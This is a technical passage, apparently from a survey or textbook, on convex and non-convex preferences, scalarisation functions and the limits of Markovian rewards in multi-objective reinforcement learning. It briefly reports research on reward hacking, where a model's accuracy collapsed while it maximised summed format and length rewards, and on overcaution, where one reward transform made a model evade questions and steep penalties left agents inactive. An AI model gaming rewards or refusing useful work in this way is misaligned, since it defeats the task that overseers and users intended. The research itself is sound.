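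A jump does not prove a violation, however. The person with x + y also jumps, although her preferences are convex and she is indifferent among all divisions at r = 1. To distinguish her from the person with x² + y², a trainer could set r = 1 and offer a bonus that increases both results of an even split by the same percentage. The person with x + y will choose the split for any bonus, however small, while the person with x² + y² will refuse it until the bonus exceeds about 41%, when the split yields more than 7.07 units of each and scores more than 100.

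The economist Harold Hotelling pointed out in 1935 that a sudden jump in what someone buys may reveal a range of options that she avoids, but not how much she dislikes them. The trainer can measure that dislike by raising the bonus on one of those options until it is chosen.

Gaps in the available options can cause jumps as well. If the gym offers only A and B, even an athlete whose utility is x × y will switch from one to the other after a tiny improvement. Fennell gives the example of a stable owner who can't get rid of a fraction of a horse when the price of oats rises slightly. Anyone who sees a jump should check that the person could have chosen something in between.

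### Non-convex preferences in markets

Economists have studied these jumps because they can prevent supply from matching demand. Suppose several people each bring one loaf and one cheese to a market, and all have the utility function x² + y², where x is the number of loaves and y the number of cheeses. If one good is cheaper, everyone wants only that good. If the prices are equal, each person wants either two loaves or two cheeses, which score 4, rather than one of each, which scores 2.

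One person alone can't get what she wants at any price. Two people can swap, so that one has both loaves and the other has both cheeses. Three people have three loaves and three cheeses between them, but at equal prices the closest their demand can come to that supply is four loaves and two cheeses, or the reverse. With 1,001 people the mismatch is still one loaf and one cheese, which is negligible in a market of that size.

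This is an instance of a theorem that the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley and Jon Folkman worked out in private correspondence and Ross Starr published in 1969. Each person has a set of baskets they are willing to choose. Let L be the radius of a ball large enough to cover any one of these sets, and let N be the number of goods. Starr's *Shapley–Folkman theorem* states that when there are at least as many people as goods, any total that people could reach if they accepted averages lies within L√N of a total they can reach without averaging. In the market, L is √2 and N is 2, so the distance is at most 2. The actual distance is √2 when the number of people is odd and zero when it is even.

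The theorem also implies that, for supply and demand to match exactly, the number of people who must accept an average is at most the number of goods. In the market with three people, one can take two loaves, another two cheeses, and only the third has to settle for one of each.

Economists were working on this problem well before 1969. Michael Farrell, Francis Bator, Tjalling Koopmans and Jerome Rothenberg discussed non-convex preferences in a series of papers between 1959 and 1961. In *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences*, Shapley and Shubik (1966) showed that an economy with enough participants has an outcome that no coalition of traders can profitably upset. Goods that come only in whole units raise a related difficulty. According to Suzuki, in *On Differentiated and Indivisible Commodities*, Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 1975 that an equilibrium can exist even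 when goods are indivisible and come in many varieties. His model describes the population by the distribution of its characteristics.

These results explain why economists can often ignore non-convex preferences in a large market, but they don't help with a decision that affects only one person or one project. Fennell quotes Hagen Bobzin's remark that one more car means little to a manufacturer, but having a car or not matters considerably to a household. The operator who must choose one plan for a reservoir is in the household's position, because no operator of a second reservoir nearby will make the opposite choice and balance the total.

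### What a violation says about rationality

Disliking averaged outcomes is not irrational in any sense that decision theorists have formalised. The basic requirements of consistent choice are that a person can compare any two options and that her preferences never form a cycle, and neither concerns averages. Someone with the utility function x² + y² meets both requirements, and she will never accept a series of swaps among sure options that leaves her with something she likes less.

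Under ESR, her preferences also satisfy the independence axiom. She dislikes the combined class but has no objection to a coin toss between A and B, and would choose the toss over the class.

Fennell makes a related point about people who play the lottery. Suppose a woman has $5,000 and wants a car that costs $10,000. Her utility is 1 if she has the car and 0.4 if she keeps the $5,000. A gamble that takes all her money and gives her a 45% chance of $10,000 has an expected payout of only $4,500, but its expected utility is 0.45, which is more than the 0.4 she gets from keeping her money. Given what she wants, she is right to take it. Her preferences over sure sums are still convex, so her choice of this gamble is not evidence that she dislikes averages.

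Disliking a lottery over equally good options, by contrast, violates independence. An athlete who applies SER with x² + y² to a single coin toss between A and B has this dislike, and she is open to Green's trades if she already owns such a toss. But if she cares only about her average over a long season, tossing a coin before every session gives her an averaged outcome, and disliking that outcome violates no axiom.

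In games, a preference for pure options can affect which strategies form a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. In the gym game of Röpke and colleagues, the neighbour always runs, and the athlete gets A by running too or B by lifting. If her utility function is x × y, mixing the two helps her under SER but not under ESR, so each choice gives an equilibrium only under ESR. If her function is x² + y² instead, mixing lowers her score under SER, and each choice gives an equilibrium under both criteria.

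Röpke and colleagues prove that if every player has a quasi-convex utility function, the equilibria in which nobody randomises are the same under SER and ESR. They also show that under SER a game can have no equilibrium, even if every utility function is strictly convex, but always has one if the functions are all continuous and quasi-concave.

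## Choosing a function to combine the objectives

Convexity rules out some formulas for combining objectives, but many remain. If the athlete is indifferent between A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4), convexity implies that their average, (2.5, 2.5), is at least as good as either, but it doesn't determine how she should rank a balanced session worth only (2, 2). Formulas that all give convex preferences rank this session differently because they differ in how far plenty of one objective can make up for a shortage of another.

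### The main forms

In the table, x and y are positive amounts, a and b are positive weights, and s and t are targets or thresholds.

| Form | Score | Quasi-concave? | Judgment it expresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weighting | ax + by | Always | A unit of x is worth the same amount of y however much there is of each |
| Power mean | (axᵖ + byᵖ)^(1/p), with a + b = 1 | Only if p ≤ 1 | For p below 1, a unit is worth more when that objective is scarce |
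| Product | xᵃ × yᵇ | Always | A 1% gain in x always offsets the same percentage loss of y |
| Minimum | min{ax, by} | Always | Only the worst-served objective matters |
| Distance to a target | −√(a(x − s)² + b(y − t)²) | Always | Missing the target is bad in any direction |
| All thresholds met | 1 if x ≥ s and y ≥ t, otherwise 0 | Always | Nothing makes up for missing a standard |
| Number of thresholds met | One point for each | No | Each standard counts separately |

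The power mean includes several of the other forms. It equals the weighted sum when its exponent p is 1, approaches the product as p approaches 0, and approaches the smaller of the two amounts as p goes to negative infinity.

Economists call this family constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights, the athlete's rate of substitution of strength for fitness is (y/x)^(1 − p). At B, where she has little fitness, this rate is 1 if p = 1, 2 if p = ½, 4 if p = 0 and 16 if p = −1. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), is the percentage change in y/x that goes with a 1% change in the rate. It is the same at every vector.

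The requirement that p ≤ 1 follows from the shape of xᵖ. For exponents between 0 and 1, xᵖ is concave, so the sum is concave. Raising the sum to the power 1/p preserves the ranking, so the upper sets (all vectors scoring at least a given value) are convex. For negative exponents, xᵖ is convex, but the power 1/p reverses the ranking, so the upper sets are again convex. For exponents above 1, xᵖ is convex and the power 1/p preserves the ranking, so the average of two different, equally good vectors scores below both.

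### A lopsided session against a modest compromise

Suppose the gym's combined class loses part of the hour to changing equipment, so it is worth C = (2, 2). Every power mean gives C a score of 2, because both of its amounts are 2. The score of A depends on the exponent, as shown below for equal weights.

| Exponent p | A = (4, 1) | C = (2, 2) | Average (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 2 | 2.5 |
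| 1 (linear) | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ½ | 2.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0 (product) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| No lower limit (minimum) | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |

The power mean of two unequal amounts rises with the exponent, so A and C tie only when the exponent is 0. The athlete prefers C below 0 and A above 0. With an exponent of ½, her preferences are strictly convex, but she still prefers A, the lopsided session. Convex preferences favour averages of good options, and C falls short of the average of A and B. A designer who wants the agent to choose C therefore needs a stronger condition than convexity.

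The table can also be used to find the exponent, by asking the athlete what value of c would make a balanced session (c, c) as good as A. If she ties A with B, equal weights are reasonable, and an answer of 2.25 implies an exponent of ½, while 1.6 implies −1. Asking the same question about a more lopsided session tests whether one exponent fits all her answers. With an exponent of ½, she should match (9, 1) with (4, 4), and with −1, she should match it with (1.8, 1.8).

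### Targets and thresholds

A target suits objectives whose value can get too high, such as room temperature. Where more is always better, designers sometimes put the target at an ideal point that no option reaches, and the ranking then depends on where that point is. C is closer than A to a target of (4, 4), at a distance of 2.83 compared with 3, but A is closer to a target of (5, 5), at 4.12 compared with 4.24. As the target moves further away along this diagonal, the ranking approaches that of the plain sum x + y.

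Tchebycheff scalarisation uses the largest weighted shortfall from the target instead of the straight-line distance. With equal weights and a target of (5, 5), A falls short by 4 and C by 3, so C ranks above A. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for learning agents, found a smoothed version of this rule the most robust when the available trade-offs were highly non-convex. The target there was the ideal point, which the agent does not know in advance, so the researchers used an estimate that moved during training. As the estimate moves, the function the agent is maximising can change.

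Requiring every objective to reach its threshold gives convex preferences, but counting the thresholds met does not. If both thresholds are 3, A and B each meet one, while their average meets none. Subtracting a fixed penalty for missing a threshold also fails to give convex preferences, and the Debreu–Koopmans theorem implies the same for any sum with a jump in it. For example, if the score is x + y, minus 10 when x is below 3, then (3, 0) and (2, 11) both score 3, but their average, (2.5, 5.5), scores −2. Capping each amount at its threshold and adding the results, as in min{x, 3} + min{y, 3}, gives a concave function.

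Designers often replace a sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Multiplying two such curves keeps preferences convex because the logarithm of a logistic curve is concave, but adding them does not.

Smoothing the minimum can cause a similar problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) defines a soft maximum as a weighted average of the amounts, with weights that grow exponentially with each amount. Reversing the sign in the exponent gives a soft minimum. With weights of e^(−x) and e^(−y), the score is 1.27 for (2, 1) and 1.14 for A, so adding two units of fitness lowers the score. The soft minimum is also not quasi-concave when the amounts are far enough apart. The alternative −ln(e^(−x) + e^(−y)) is concave and increases with both amounts.

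### Reasons for a concave form

The most familiar reason to choose a concave function is diminishing returns. If each further unit of an objective does less good than the one before, the objective's score should be concave, and a sum of concave scores is also concave. Diminishing returns are a factual assumption about each objective, and the assumption can be false. For example, half a bridge is useless, so building the second half does more good than building the first.

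A concave form can also protect the worst-served objective. Under ln x + ln y, a small gain in strength at A counts four times as much as an equal gain in fitness. A lower exponent gives stronger protection, but then even a very large gain in fitness may not make up for low strength. With an exponent of −1, a session with fitness x and strength 1 scores 2x/(x + 1), which is always below C's score of 2, so C beats even (1,000,000, 1). With an exponent of 0, the same session beats C once x exceeds 4. Before choosing an exponent, a designer should decide whether any gain in fitness could justify leaving strength at 1.

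Doubt about the weights gives a different argument. Suppose a designer is confident that the score should be a weighted sum but has only a set W of plausible weights. A cautious rule scores each option by the lowest weighted sum it can get:

u(P) = the minimum of w·P over all w in W,

where w·P means w₁P₁ + w₂P₂. This function is concave whatever W contains. For any w in W,

w·(tP + (1 − t)Q) = t(w·P) + (1 − t)(w·Q) ≥ t u(P) + (1 − t) u(Q).

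Since this holds for every w, it holds for the w that gives the mixture its lowest sum. The proof works for any number of objectives.

If the weight on fitness is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the two weights add up to 1, A scores 1.9 and C scores 2. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6, A scores 2.2 and wins. C wins whenever the lowest plausible weight on fitness is below one third. If only one weight is plausible, the rule is linear weighting, and if every weight from 0 to 1 is plausible, it is the minimum. The product can also be written this way if the weights needn't add up to 1, because √(x × y) is the lowest value of ½(kx + y/k) over all positive k.

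A designer who is unsure of the weights, assigns probabilities to them and averages the resulting scores still gets a weighted sum, with the average weights. If those are equal, A beats C by 2.5 to 2. The concave form comes from judging each option by its worst case instead, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory of bets with unknown odds. Someone who rejects such caution for bets has little reason to accept it for weights.

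### Zero points and units

Changing where a scale starts doesn't affect the ranking under linear weighting, because adding 1 to every fitness amount raises every option's score equally. It can change the ranking when the amounts are multiplied. A and C tie at 4, but if both scales start one unit lower, their amounts become (5, 2) and (3, 3), and they score 10 and 9. Multiplying also makes no sense for negative amounts, since (−2, −3) would score 6. The product suits objectives with a real zero, such as income or litres of water, better than ratings on an invented scale.

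Changing an objective's units doesn't affect how the product ranks options, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. In a weighted sum, a power mean or a weighted minimum, the designer can cancel the change by adjusting the weights. Problems arise when a designer picks a curve without accounting for the units, because the curve's effect depends on them.

The choice of function can reduce cooperation, as it does in the public goods game that Orzan, Acar and colleagues model in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*. Each player either invests some coins or keeps them. The game multiplies the total investment by a factor f and divides the result equally among all players. A player's utility is her share raised to the power β, plus the coins she kept. In simulations with learning agents, values of β below 1, which make the utility function concave,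 strongly reduced cooperation.

Suppose two players have 4 coins each, with f = 1.5 and β = ½. If both invest, each has a utility of √6, or about 2.45. A player who keeps her coins while the other invests gets √3 + 4, or about 5.73, so keeping is better. If we count the same coins in units of forty, each player starts with 0.1. Each then gets about 0.39 if both invest, while a player who keeps her coins when the other invests gets about 0.37, so investing is better. Investing is also better if the other player keeps her coins. The square root shrinks numbers above 1 and enlarges numbers between 0 and 1, so the unit of account determines whether the concave form encourages or discourages cooperation.

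### Concave transformations as a safeguard

An agent that maximises a weighted sum will accept any loss on one objective for a large enough gain on another. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose transforming each objective before adding, with a concave function that falls steeply for losses. Two candidates are:

- f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) for all x
- g(x) = ln(1 + x) for gains, and 1 − e^(−x) for losses

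Under either function, a loss of 2 lowers the score by about 6.4. With f, no gain on one other objective can make up for this loss, because f never exceeds 1. With g, a gain of about 594 is enough, so its protection is limited. But f protects more strongly because it gives little credit for large gains, and raising an amount from 5 to 500 adds less than 0.01 to the score.

Simulated agents in small grid worlds behave as these formulas suggest. When an agent could collect food and drink, it settled on one of them under the plain sum but alternated between them under f or g. When gold was added, worth sixteen times as much per step as food, the agent with g spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps on gold and gave up a little food and drink, while the agent with f spent only 40 steps on gold. Neither function is best for every task. In a box-pushing puzzle, g did worse than a rule with a carefully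 tuned threshold, and rescaling the rewards changed the results.

Steep penalties can also stop an agent from acting at all. An action that delivers (3, −1) has a plain sum of 2, but it scores about −0.77 with f and −0.33 with g, so doing nothing scores higher under both. The more objectives designers add, the more likely it is that every useful action harms at least one of them. A possible remedy is for the agent to consult a person when it would take an action under the plain sum but not under the concave score.

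In *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, Pihlakas and Pyykkö (2024) built test environments around such problems, including diminishing returns and homeostasis (keeping a quantity near a healthy level, as with body temperature). In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran similar tests on language models and reported systematic failures that resemble runaway maximisation. These failures are a reason to train for balance, but they aren't evidence that a concave reward would produce it.

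### Combining rewards for language models

Developers often train language models on several rewards at once, such as one for accuracy and another for format. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most research reduces these to one number, using methods that include fixed weights, weights that change during training, and Tchebycheff scalarisation.

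Combining objectives with fixed weights can make a model less accurate even as it improves on other objectives. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose linear reward improved its grounding and cost while its answers became less accurate. Yuan, Fan and colleagues gave a model equal rewards for correct answers, correct format and suitable length on mathematics problems (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

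A wrong answer in the right format and length scores 2 out of 3, but a correct one scores 3, so the sum ranked the best answers first. The model learned format and length, the easy parts, so quickly that it produced few correct answers to learn from. Yuan and colleagues responded by raising the weights of rewards that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. A concave function automatically gives more weight to lagging rewards, because its slope is steeper at low amounts. On one model, average accuracy across three tests was 60.7% with adaptive weights and 37.5% with fixed weights. But the plain average of the accuracy, format and length scores fell from 75.4 with fixed weights to 66.8 with adaptive ones. Whether adaptive weights were better therefore depends on how one combines the three scores.

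Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tested a concave function in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. They left the helpfulness reward unchanged and replaced a harmlessness reward r with ln(1 + r) when r was positive and 2r when it was negative. A second language model compared the new model's answers with those of a model trained on the sum of the original rewards. It judged 55% of the pairs equally harmless and rated the new model's answer more harmless in 75% of the rest. Excluding ties, it rated the new model's answer more helpful in 52% of the comparisons.

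The gain depended on the exact function. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues changed 2r to r, the function was still concave, but the model began to evade questions and won only 7% of the helpfulness comparisons that had a winner. The model was also small, with 2 billion parameters.

Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *C-MORAL*, where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to improve some properties of a drug molecule while preserving others. The starting model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules. Training on the arithmetic mean of the property scores lowered this to 24.2%, while training on the geometric mean, which is the power mean with exponent 0, raised it to 39.7%. Passing each property through an S-shaped logistic curve before taking the geometric mean raised it to 48.9%. This last reward is quasi-concave in the properties themselves because it multiplies logistic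 curves. Gao and colleagues did not report a run that combined the curves with the arithmetic mean, so differences in scale may explain part of the arithmetic mean's poor result.

Non-linear forms also consistently degraded performance in PPO, a standard training algorithm, according to *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). PPO relies on an estimate of how much better an action is than average, and the combined quantity was no longer such an estimate. Yet Gao and colleagues applied a soft minimum to such estimates in a different algorithm and achieved a success rate of 37.3%, compared with 9.5% for the arithmetic mean. A function that expresses the right preference can therefore help or harm training, depending on where in the algorithm the designer applies it.

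## Writing the combined preference as a single reward

Most reinforcement-learning programs maximise one number, so a designer who has chosen a function for combining objectives usually has to express that function as a reward. The standard reward is Markovian, written R(s, a), and depends only on the current state s and the action a. The athlete has the same two options every time she visits the gym, so her problem has one state, and a Markovian reward consists of one number for running and another for lifting.

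The rewards in a run add up to its return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program ranks each policy π by its expected return, J(π) = E[G].

Linear weighting fits this format. As *AETDICE* (2026) explains, a linear function gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging, so the agent can maximise the reward w₁R₁ + w₂R₂. A non-linear function also fits if it is applied to each step's amounts separately, which Mertens and colleagues call "returns of scalarised rewards". If the athlete scores every session by x × y, that score is the reward. Difficulties arise when a non-linear function is applied to totals or averages instead.

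### Why no reward can favour a coin flip

If the athlete uses x × y under SER, she prefers a coin toss between A = (4, 1) and B = (1, 4) to always choosing either one. No single reward can rank the coin toss strictly above both.

To prove this, take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, and let M be the policy of tossing a fair coin at the start and following π₁ or π₂ from then on. Half of M's runs are runs of π₁ and half are runs of π₂, so

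J(M) = ½J(π₁) + ½J(π₂).

The average of two numbers is never above the larger one or below the smaller one, so M cannot be strictly better or strictly worse than both policies. This rules out the preference against coin tosses that x² + y² produces under SER.

The proof relies only on each run having one number as its return, so it still holds if the reward depends on everything that has happened in the run, and if the agent has a memory. A strict preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom, which every ranking by expected return obeys. The designer could make the coin toss one of the best policies by giving running and lifting equal rewards, but always running would be just as good, so the agent would have no reason to toss the coin.

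*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports a result by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a Markovian reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, under the fifth axiom, putting the same step in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by γ.

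### Only weighted sums qualify

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove a more specific result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Suppose several rewards R₁, …, Rₖ share a discount factor, and a designer ranks policies using only their expected returns under these rewards, J₁, …, Jₖ. If any Markovian reward reproduces the designer's ranking, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ does too.

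The proof represents each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Every expected return is a linear function of these frequencies. If two policies have the same J₁, …, Jₖ, the designer's rule ranks them equally, so they must have the same expected return under the single reward. A linear function that depends only on k other linear functions is a weighted sum of them, up to a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem but needs only the lotteries that some policy can produce.

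The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. A designer who only wants one particular policy to be optimal can give a reward of 1 for its actions and 0 for all others, provided the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment.

By that standard, several natural rules have no single reward except in degenerate cases.

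| Rule for ranking policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Maximin: the lowest of the expected returns | One objective has the lowest return under every policy |
| Lexicographic: the first objective, with later ones breaking ties | All objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same order or its exact reverse |
| Number of thresholds met | Every policy meets the same thresholds |
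| Maximise J₂ once J₁ reaches c | The two objectives rank policies identically, or J₁ never exceeds c, or J₁ never falls below c |

For example, if the athlete's average strength is below her average fitness under every policy, maximin is the same as maximising strength. Maximin also reduces to a single reward if all the objectives rank policies identically. Skalse and Abate's statement omits this exception.

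The formula 100x + y reproduces strict priorities when both amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 99. This is consistent with the lexicographic result because the averages that policies produce need not be whole numbers. A policy that gains 0.001 of x and loses 1 of y is better lexicographically, yet its score falls by 0.9. With a larger weight on x, the formula still fails, but only for smaller gains. If only the best policy matters, however, a large enough weight works when there are finitely many states and actions, because it only has to separate a finite number of deterministic policies.

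Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, keep the reward as a list of numbers that the agent compares in order of priority. This amounts to dropping von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Optimal policies then keep many of the useful properties they have with a single reward. Shakerinava and colleagues show that this is not true of problems with constraints, such as the rule in the last row of the table.

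### Preferences over single outcomes

Under ESR, a coin flip between two policies is never better than both, so the coin-flip proof does not apply. A Markovian reward can still fail, because the value of an action may depend on what the agent has already accumulated in the run. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the total. They prefer a sure 5, with a utility of 2.24, to an even chance of 11 or nothing, with an average utility of 1.66. The first unit adds 1 to their utility and the second adds only 0.41, but a Markovian reward must assign the same value to both if they come from the same action in the same state.

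Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markovian rewards rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. So no Markovian reward can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another's. The theorem applies to rankings of all conceivable sequences. It can fail in a tree-shaped environment, where only one path leads to each state, because the state then determines the past.

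Adding a record of the past to the state gives every environment this property. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) prove in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* that the agent needs to know only the current state, the objective vector accumulated so far and the number of steps left.

Their proof extends the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

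V(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] },

where s′ is the next state. This equation adds up rewards as they arrive, which doesn't work if the utility function applies to the total. Suppose utility is the product of two totals, and the agent can choose between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). Scored separately, the first future is better, by 1 to 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), the first leads to (1, 11), with a utility of 11, and the second to (10, 10), with a utility of 100.

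Let r be the accumulated vector and t the number of steps left, and let R(s, a) now stand for the objective vector from one step. Without discounting, the extended equation is

V(s, r, t) = max over a of E[V(s′, r + R(s, a), t − 1)], with V(s, r, 0) = u(r).

The utility function u applies only at the end of the run. Suppose the athlete has two sessions left before a fitness test, and her utility is her total fitness multiplied by her total strength. We solve the equation backwards from the second session.

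- If she ran first, r is (4, 1). Running again would give (8, 2), with a utility of 16, and lifting would give (5, 5), with a utility of 25. She should lift, so V = 25.
- If she lifted first, r is (1, 4). By the same calculation she should run, and V is again 25.
- Before the first session, r is (0, 0). Either choice leads to a value of 25, so she can start with either.

A policy that ignores the past does worse. Doing the same thing in both sessions scores 16, and choosing by coin toss before each session averages 20.5, because the two sessions differ only half the time.

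Once the state includes r, a single reward can express this preference. The reward after each session is the increase in the athlete's utility, which is 4 for the first session and then 21 for switching or 12 for repeating. These rewards add up to the utility of the total, and each depends only on the enlarged state and the action.

A calendar could replace the record here, since the athlete can plan to run first and lift second. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example where a calendar would not work. The first step gives the agent a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random. The agent then chooses one of the same two vectors, and its utility is the smaller of its two totals. With a record of the first step, it picks the other vector and always scores 4. Without the record, it picks the wrong vector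 half the time and averages 2, even if it chooses at random.

Weighting the objectives does not remove the need to record what the agent has already done. Peng and colleagues describe a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and can deliver (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) rides before it recharges. With a weight of w on the first neighbourhood and 1 − w on the second, (1, 1) scores 1. It loses to (3, 0) if w is above one third and to (0, 2) if w is below one half, so no weights make it the best choice. To deliver (1, 1), the taxi has to pick up a passenger in the first neighbourhood and later drive away from the same place without one, which requires knowing what it has already done.

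### The cost of keeping a record

Peng and colleagues keep the record manageable by rounding each accumulated amount down to a multiple of some α. The running time of their algorithm is then proportional to

|S|² × |A| × (T/α)ᵈ,

for |S| states, |A| actions, T steps and d objectives, if no step delivers more than 1 of any objective. With 100 steps and α = 1, the last factor is 10,000 for two objectives and 10 billion for five. This is still much cheaper than considering every possible history, since the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run.

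Rounding also introduces error. Peng and colleagues can make this error as small as they like by reducing α if small changes in the totals cause small changes in utility. They can't guarantee a small error for a score that jumps at a threshold, because rounding a total down can push it below the threshold.

Vamplew and Foale point out another drawback, which arises after training. An agent that has learned a fixed policy from an ordinary reward no longer needs the reward. But if the policy depends on accumulated rewards, someone has to keep measuring them. This is easy in a video game, but hard for a robot whose trainers scored its work in the laboratory with motion-capture sensors and thermal cameras.

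One solution is to train a model that predicts the rewards, but its predictions can leave out information the agent needs. In Vamplew and Foale's example, the model predicts the average, (2, 2), for the first step, although the agent has received either (4, 0) or (0, 4). The agent can no longer tell which vector it needs next, so its average utility falls from 4 to 2. If another route offers a guaranteed total of (3, 3), the agent should now take it. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if real ones won't be available later.

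### Objectives with different discount factors

Fixed weights can fail even when the designer wants a plain sum. In an example from Pitis, an agent chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its discount factor is 0.5 because the pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work is worth 0.3, and its discount factor is 0.9 because work tomorrow is nearly as useful as work today. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

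| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

No Markovian reward can make the best plan the only optimum. There is only one state, and every Markovian reward has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Playing once and then working requires the agent to know that it has already played.

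Pitis proves that this is a general problem. If the objectives can have any discount factors and each must affect the combined preference, no such preference satisfies all of his axioms. The axioms are the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem plus dynamic consistency, which means that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches the ranking made tomorrow.

Suppose two plans begin with the same action, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences in their value on each objective from tomorrow onwards. Discounting each objective by its own factor and then adding gives a difference today of w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂. Adding first and then discounting by a common factor γ gives γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂). The axioms require the two results to agree for every pair of plans. A pair with Δ₁ = 0 and Δ₂ ≠ 0 shows that γ₂ = γ, and the opposite case shows that γ₁ = γ, so the objectives must share a discount factor.

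Pitis's remedy is to multiply each weight by its objective's discount factor after every step, so that the weights depend on the past. If work and play both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.9 and 0.5. Working from then on is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent needs to store only one extra number per objective.

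The drawback is that the first day's preferences then govern every later day. After ten days, the weight on play is only about 0.3% of the weight on work, even if the agent's principals have come to value play more. Pitis proposes a compromise that mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones at each step. In his example, tastes shift over ten days towards one day of play in every ten. An agent that uses only inherited weights plays once and then works for ever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. If inherited weights make up 90% of the mix, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This schedule comes to match the later tastes and is worth only slightly less, 3.105, by the first day's standards.

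### Principals with different beliefs

Weights may also have to change when an agent acts for people who disagree about the facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine a robot dividing a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. No fixed weights produce this policy, because with fixed weights the robot would value each division the same whatever the colour. Critch and Russell prove that the robot should instead multiply each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what the robot has observed. If the cake is red, equal weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. When people share the same beliefs,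 the ratio of their weights never changes. Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell continued this work in 2018. Pitis objects that such policies are wasteful if the agent knows more than the people it serves. If the robot already knows that the cake is red, the policy gives Alice 30 and Bob nothing, while an even split gives them 40 in total.

### Weights, memory or the whole policy

Before writing a reward, a designer should check whether a coin flip between two policies can ever be strictly better or worse than both. If it can, no reward will work, and the agent has to maximise a function of the whole policy, such as u(E[X]). If it can't, the designer should then check whether the best action depends on what has already happened in the run. The athlete's x × y needs no memory if it scores each session, needs memory if it scores the totals from two sessions, and needs an objective for the whole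 policy if it scores long-run averages.

| Preference | What the designer needs |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with one discount factor | Fixed weights |
| Any function of each step's amounts, added over steps | One reward, equal to the function's value |
| Weighted sum with several discount factors | Memory of one changing weight per objective |
| Weighted sum for people with different beliefs | Memory of how well each person predicted the observations |
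| Non-linear function of each run's totals (ESR) | Memory of the accumulated vector and the steps left |
| Non-linear function of average totals (SER), including maximin | An objective defined on the whole policy |
| Strict priorities among average totals | An objective defined on the whole policy, or a list of rewards in order of priority |

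## Finding the best option or policy

When no single reward expresses a preference, the agent has to search directly for the policy that maximises the utility function. How hard that search is depends on both the preferences and the feasible set, which is the set of objective vectors the agent can deliver. The feasible set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Convex preferences concern how someone ranks those averages, whether or not the agent can deliver them.

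### Four combinations

Suppose the athlete has a whole season ahead and cares only about her average session, so SER applies. With fitness on the horizontal axis and strength on the vertical axis, A = (4, 1) is at the lower right and B = (1, 4) is at the upper left.

- Convex preferences, convex feasible set. The athlete can divide her sessions between running and lifting as she likes, so the feasible set is the straight segment from B to A. Under x × y, the highest curve of equal utility that reaches the segment touches it at (2.5, 2.5). Small steps towards that point raise her utility all the way, from 4 to 6.25.
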